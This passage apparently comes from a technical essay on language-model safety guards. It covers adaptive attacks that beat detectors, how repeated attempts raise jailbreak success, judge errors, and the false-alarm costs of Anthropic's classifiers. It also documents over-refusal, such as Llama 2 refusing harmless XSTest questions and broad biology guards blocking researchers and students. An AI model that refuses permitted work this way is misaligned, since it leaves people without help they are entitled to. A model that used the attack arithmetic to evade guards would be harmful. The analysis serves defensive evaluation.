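Separate guards have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four label-only detectors against attackers that could see the detectors' scores. The attackers reached success rates above 90% against three of the detectors and 71% against the fourth.

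### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a guard misses each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a guard misses 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

Real attempts are not independent. Some goals are harder to disguise than others, and an attacker's rewordings resemble one another, so a guard that catches one will often catch the next. An attacker who learns from refusals has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to work. In these invented cases, the guard always misses 5% of first attempts:

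| How the misses arise | Goals reached within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt on every goal has a 5% chance | 64% |
| Attempts have a 50% chance on a tenth of goals and no chance on the rest | 10% |
| Attempts always work on 5% of goals and never on the rest | 5% |
| The chance starts at 5% and rises by one point with each attempt | 96% |

For undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 40 independent attempts, each with a 12.2% chance of success, would succeed on 99.5% of goals, more than the 94% in the adaptive test. Repetition could therefore account for the whole increase. But if the fixed attacks always work on the same goals and never on the others, repetition accounts for none of it. Running the fixed attacks 40 times per goal would help show how much of the increase comes from repetition.

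Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed how much these differences between goals can matter. They sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama 2 assistants under 49 settings, some of which made the answers more random. About 20% of requests succeeded in nearly every setting when they counted one answer per request. When they counted the best of 49 answers, more requests succeeded in the more random settings, because randomness made many requests that had almost never worked succeed occasionally.

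Chouldechova and colleagues also found published comparisons that ignore the number of attempts. In one, a method that reached 89% of goals had 392 answers per goal, while the method it was compared with reached 31% with one answer per goal. In another, researchers gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts each, and the best reached 88% on one Llama 2 assistant. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on the same assistant by sending the undisguised requests 50 times, though a different judge scored the answers.

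An attacker gains nothing by resending an identical prompt to a guard that always gives it the same verdict. A guard that samples its reasoning before giving a verdict may occasionally change that verdict, as in Na's test. An operator can prevent this by storing verdicts or turning off random sampling.

### Reading a robustness claim

Errors by the judge that decides whether an attack worked can lower the measured success rate, as they probably did in FAR.AI's test. They can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half of the time on each of two systems, but the measured success rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would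 not reveal the problem, because it is about 80% on both systems.

Mistaking failed attacks for successful ones distorts results much more when each goal is attempted repeatedly. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successful, independently each time, a guard that stops every attack will appear to fail on 55% of goals after 40 attempts per goal.

A reader can check a claim about robustness against this list:

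| Question | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developers hold out? | A random part of the training collection | Whole attack families, reserved before training, with harmless prompts in the same disguises |
| Who attacked? | A list of published jailbreaks | People or programs that worked against this guard, plus the published list |
| How many attempts did they have? | The claim does not say | Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts per goal, with the same limits for every guard |
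| Who judged success? | One model that no one checked | A judge whose two error rates people measured separately for each guard and type of attack |

The 0% adaptive result for Qwen3-8B with activation training can be stated more exactly using the list. According to one judge model, a 7-billion-parameter attacker trained on 15 of the 100 goals reached none of the 100 in 40 attempts at each. With 100 goals, a true success rate of up to about 4% would still be consistent with that result.

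## What hardening costs harmless users

A guard can stop every disguised attack by blocking anything unusual, so a robustness score means little without a count of the harmless requests it blocked. These requests are often a small share of all traffic but a large share of what biologists or security researchers ask. Nearly all the evidence on wrongful blocking comes from guards that output scores without rationales, or from assistants that refuse requests themselves.

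### Why hardened guards block more

If an odd format appears only in harmful training examples, a guard can learn to treat the format itself as a sign of harm. *DARWIN*'s guard blocked far more everyday questions when it was trained without disguised harmless requests.

Models can learn to treat single words as signs of harm in the same way. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's assistant Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, and it refused to help them obtain illegal drugs. They attribute such refusals to overfitting on words that usually appear in harmful requests.

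Developers sometimes block a format on purpose. Sharma and colleagues blocked codes and also instructed their request guard to flag any conversation too garbled to understand. The rule on codes blocks even a parent who wants a code for a treasure hunt.

The hardest cases are requests that a harmless person and an attacker would word identically. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Better training cannot separate identical requests, so the developer has to allow both or block both. If the policy blocks both, the vaccine researcher's blocked request may not count as a false positive, because the guard followed the policy.

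### Moving the threshold

By moving the blocking threshold, an operator trades misses against false alarms. These invented figures show the choices for one guard:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 8% |

Suppose developers harden this guard, and at a threshold of 0.5 it now catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones. The operator could have achieved the same result without the training by lowering the old guard's threshold to 0.2. If the hardened guard instead catches 95% and blocks 0.05%, the training has made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Comparing guards at the same false-positive rate distinguishes these cases.

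Sharma and colleagues tuned their two thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within three limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the guards could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in long conversations, and the whole system could refuse at most 5% of single requests. On OR-Bench, the guards could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points.

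### A million requests

Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so even a low false-positive rate produces many more false alarms than catches. If a guard reads a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and catches 95 of those, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would also make it flag about 1,000 harmless requests.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
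| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 500 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 0.9% | 16% |

The first guard's precision is below 1% in this traffic, but it would be 99% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

The first guard prevents 95 harmful answers but raises 9,999 false alarms, so it is worth running only if a harmful answer does more than about 105 times as much damage as a false alarm. For the second guard, the ratio is about 5. Preventing help with a biological weapon easily justifies running either guard, but preventing a rude joke may not justify running either.

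False alarms are also unevenly spread. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests concern biology and every false alarm falls on one of them, so people who never ask about biology are unaffected. The guard with a 1% false-positive rate would then block practically every biology question, and the one with a 0.05% rate would block 5% of them.

### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

XSTest contains 250 handwritten harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. They cover ten types, with 25 questions each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violent acts in video games, historical events, and private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are harmful versions made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Without these, an assistant could get a perfect score by answering everything.

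When Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 with its original system prompt, it refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Without the system prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. The model outright refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as a video game, although it had mostly recognised the context. In one refusal, it declined to help with killing "in a video game or in real life". A guard model could fail in the same way, by identifying the harmless reading in its rationale and then blocking the request anyway.

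OR-Bench serves the same purpose with a larger set of harmless requests that language models wrote to look harmful. Neither benchmark predicts how often a guard will block real traffic, because nearly every harmless item was chosen to look suspicious. XSTest's questions are also single English sentences, whereas inputs in a sample of traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai, averaged about 19,000 tokens. A guard that learned to block all role-play and ciphers could still get a perfect score on XSTest, which contains neither.

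Results for the chemical-weapons guards that Sharma and colleagues built show how much the choice of harmless inputs matters:

| Harmless inputs | Blocked by the guards |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chatbot users' questions about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam | 26% |

The first two figures exclude conversations that the assistant refused on its own. The first represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. A chemist who asked only graduate-level questions would have had about one in four blocked. Larger guards blocked fewer of these exam questions while catching the same share of attacks, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

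### From 44% to 0.05%

The published refusal rates for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers fell nearly a thousandfold between the prototype and the early 2026 version. All refusal figures below are for production traffic. In the last four rows, cost is relative to the separate pair of guards.

| System | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all weapons rules | about 44% | not stated |
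| Improved method, same rules | about 1.74% | not stated |
| Improved method, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points added | 23.7% of the assistant's cost |
| 2026: separate guards for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| 2026: single guard that reads both | 0.038% | 150% |
| 2026: single guard with a screening classifier | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| 2026: probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5% |

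The biggest drop in the refusal rate, from 44% to 1.74%, happened without the rules being narrowed. Sharma and colleagues credit a much longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and more varied training data. They also built the guards from a smaller model, which reduced the cost. The next figure, 0.38%, is for a policy that covers only chemical weapons, so the further drop can't be attributed to technical improvement alone.

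The 2026 pair of guards had the same basic design as the 2025 pair but refused far less, probably in part because Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter limit on refusals. They chose thresholds at which the guards refused only 0.1% of WildChat.

Although the single guard and the pair were both set to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the single guard refused about half as much production traffic. Seeing the question may have helped it clear answers that looked suspicious on their own.

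The later changes mainly saved money. Adding the screening classifier and updating the models left refusals almost unchanged, and the final system refused slightly more than the one before it. The probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial of the final system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the single guard, and the saving relative to the older pair is about 29-fold.

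### Biology and cybersecurity in 2026

These low rates depended on narrow rules. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with guards that covered most of biology and chemistry and a wide range of cybersecurity work. The guards triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05%, but widening the policy clearly undid much of the gain from better classifiers.

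Anthropic deliberately blocked a wide range of biology requests. Its later post explains that the guards had a safety margin, which covered requests that were very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the guards.

Outside tests show how this margin affects harmless users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI had nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. In a small test by a pseudonymous author, seconds0, the guards blocked 43 of 120 exam questions. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Because seconds0 deliberately included sensitive subjects, the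 overall 36% is not an estimate of how often the guards block ordinary requests.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the guard. In its own tests, the new guard diverted about 85% fewer biology requests from Fable 5. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students. Anthropic says it checked that the new guard still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figures for how many it misses.

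Cybersecurity guards have loosened in some ways and tightened in others. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, according to its *System Card* (2026), published on September 1. The guards still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. They allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that flags on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5% for Opus 5. Searches in compiled programs remained blocked because attackers use them more often than defenders do, which also shuts out defenders who have only the compiled program.

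### What happens to a flagged request

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. A refusal leaves the user without an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Fable 5 and 5.1 instead pass most flagged requests to a less capable model. Opus 5 answers flagged questions about biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive hacking. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered.

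A weaker model's answer is usually better than none, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms. If a fallback does a tenth as much harm as a refusal, the guard with a 1% false-positive rate in the example above becomes worthwhile when a miss is about 11 times as bad as a refusal, instead of 105 times. The fallback works only if the weaker model cannot give an attacker the same help.

Fallback still has costs for harmless users:

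- The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the guard may then trigger again because the original request is still there.
- The guard also reads files, search results and stored memories, so a document can cause a block that the user did nothing to provoke.
- Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request simply stops.
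- Anthropic charges for some requests that the guard blocks before the answer begins, including biology requests, to make large-scale attacks on the guards more expensive.

Anthropic says it charges only in the categories where false alarms are rarest. Cybersecurity is not one of them, so the cybersecurity guards presumably still raise more false alarms than the biology guards do.

Verified access is the third option. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser guards, to organisations and individuals it has vetted. Its life-sciences programme was open by September, and Anthropic promised in the card that looser cybersecurity guards for verified users would follow soon. Verification lets Anthropic know who is asking, which it cannot learn from the request alone, so it can help the vaccine researcher whom no classifier could distinguish from an attacker. Students and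 independent researchers may find it harder to qualify, and a vetted account can be stolen.

### Comparing the remedies

Training on paired harmless examples addresses the cause of format-based false alarms, but the benefit may be limited to inputs similar to the training data, as seems to have happened with *SingGuard-NSFA*'s guard. The mix of easy examples also matters, as SESG's gambling round showed.

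Unequal penalties are simpler but usually achieve less. Suppose training multiplies the loss on harmless examples by w. For inputs that the guard cannot tell apart, of which a share q is harmful, the score that minimises the loss is

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

With equal penalties, an even mixture gets a score of 0.5. With w = 10 it gets 0.09, so the guard no longer blocks it at a threshold of 0.5. But the score p still rises with q, so the guard ranks requests in the same order as before, and the operator could have had the same effect by raising the threshold. Real guards do not minimize the loss exactly, and a penalty that changes which part of an example the guard learns from can do more than raising the threshold would. The weighted loss for Anthropic's probe, which penalizes confident false alarms at any point in an answer, lowered the attack success rate at a fixed refusal rate.

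A cheap first check followed by a stronger one mainly saves computation, and the saving can pay for a better final judge. If the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of requests, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues' screening classifier cost about a third as much to run as the stronger guard behind it and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Running both therefore cost about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) as much as running the stronger guard on all traffic.

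The first check can raise many false alarms without disrupting harmless users, because the second can clear them. In the final system, the first check, a probe, escalated 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so the second check cleared about 99% of what the probe flagged. But the system misses any attack that either check misses. If the first check flags 97% of attacks and the second catches 97% of those, the system catches 94%.

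### The delay from reasoning

A reasoning-based guard could serve as the stronger second check, but it makes users wait. Sreedhar and colleagues timed their guards on eight processors that handled many inputs at once. The table lists the average time per input and the F1 scores on standard benchmarks and on custom policies.

| Guard | Seconds per input | Standard | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.019 | 0.832 | 0.845 |
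| One sentence of reasoning | 0.026 | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full reasoning | 0.051 | 0.841 | 0.878 |

One-sentence rationales were enough on the standard benchmarks, where they averaged about 15 tokens and full rationales about 300. On custom policies, they kept only about a quarter of the gain. The researchers also trained a guard that can work with or without reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it scored 0.847 and 0.855, so an operator with a fixed policy could benefit from training on rationales without the delay of generating them.

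These times understate how long a single user would wait, because they average over inputs processed in parallel. When Islam and colleagues ran their reasoning guard on one request at a time, a verdict took nearly ten seconds. A guard that checks an answer as it is generated cannot stop to reason after every token, so the operator has to hold the answer back or use reasoning only for suspicious cases.

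There is little evidence that the extra time spent reasoning reduces false alarms in real traffic. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained guards with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that they only prompted to reason step by step before its verdict. The prompted model blocked more production traffic, stopped fewer jailbreaks and cost more to run. It had no guard training, so the comparison does not show what reasoning would add to a trained guard.

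If an operator sent 5.5% of requests to a guard that took ten seconds, the average added delay would be only 0.55 seconds. Most users would wait no longer than before, but chemists and security researchers whose harmless questions look suspicious would often wait the full ten seconds.
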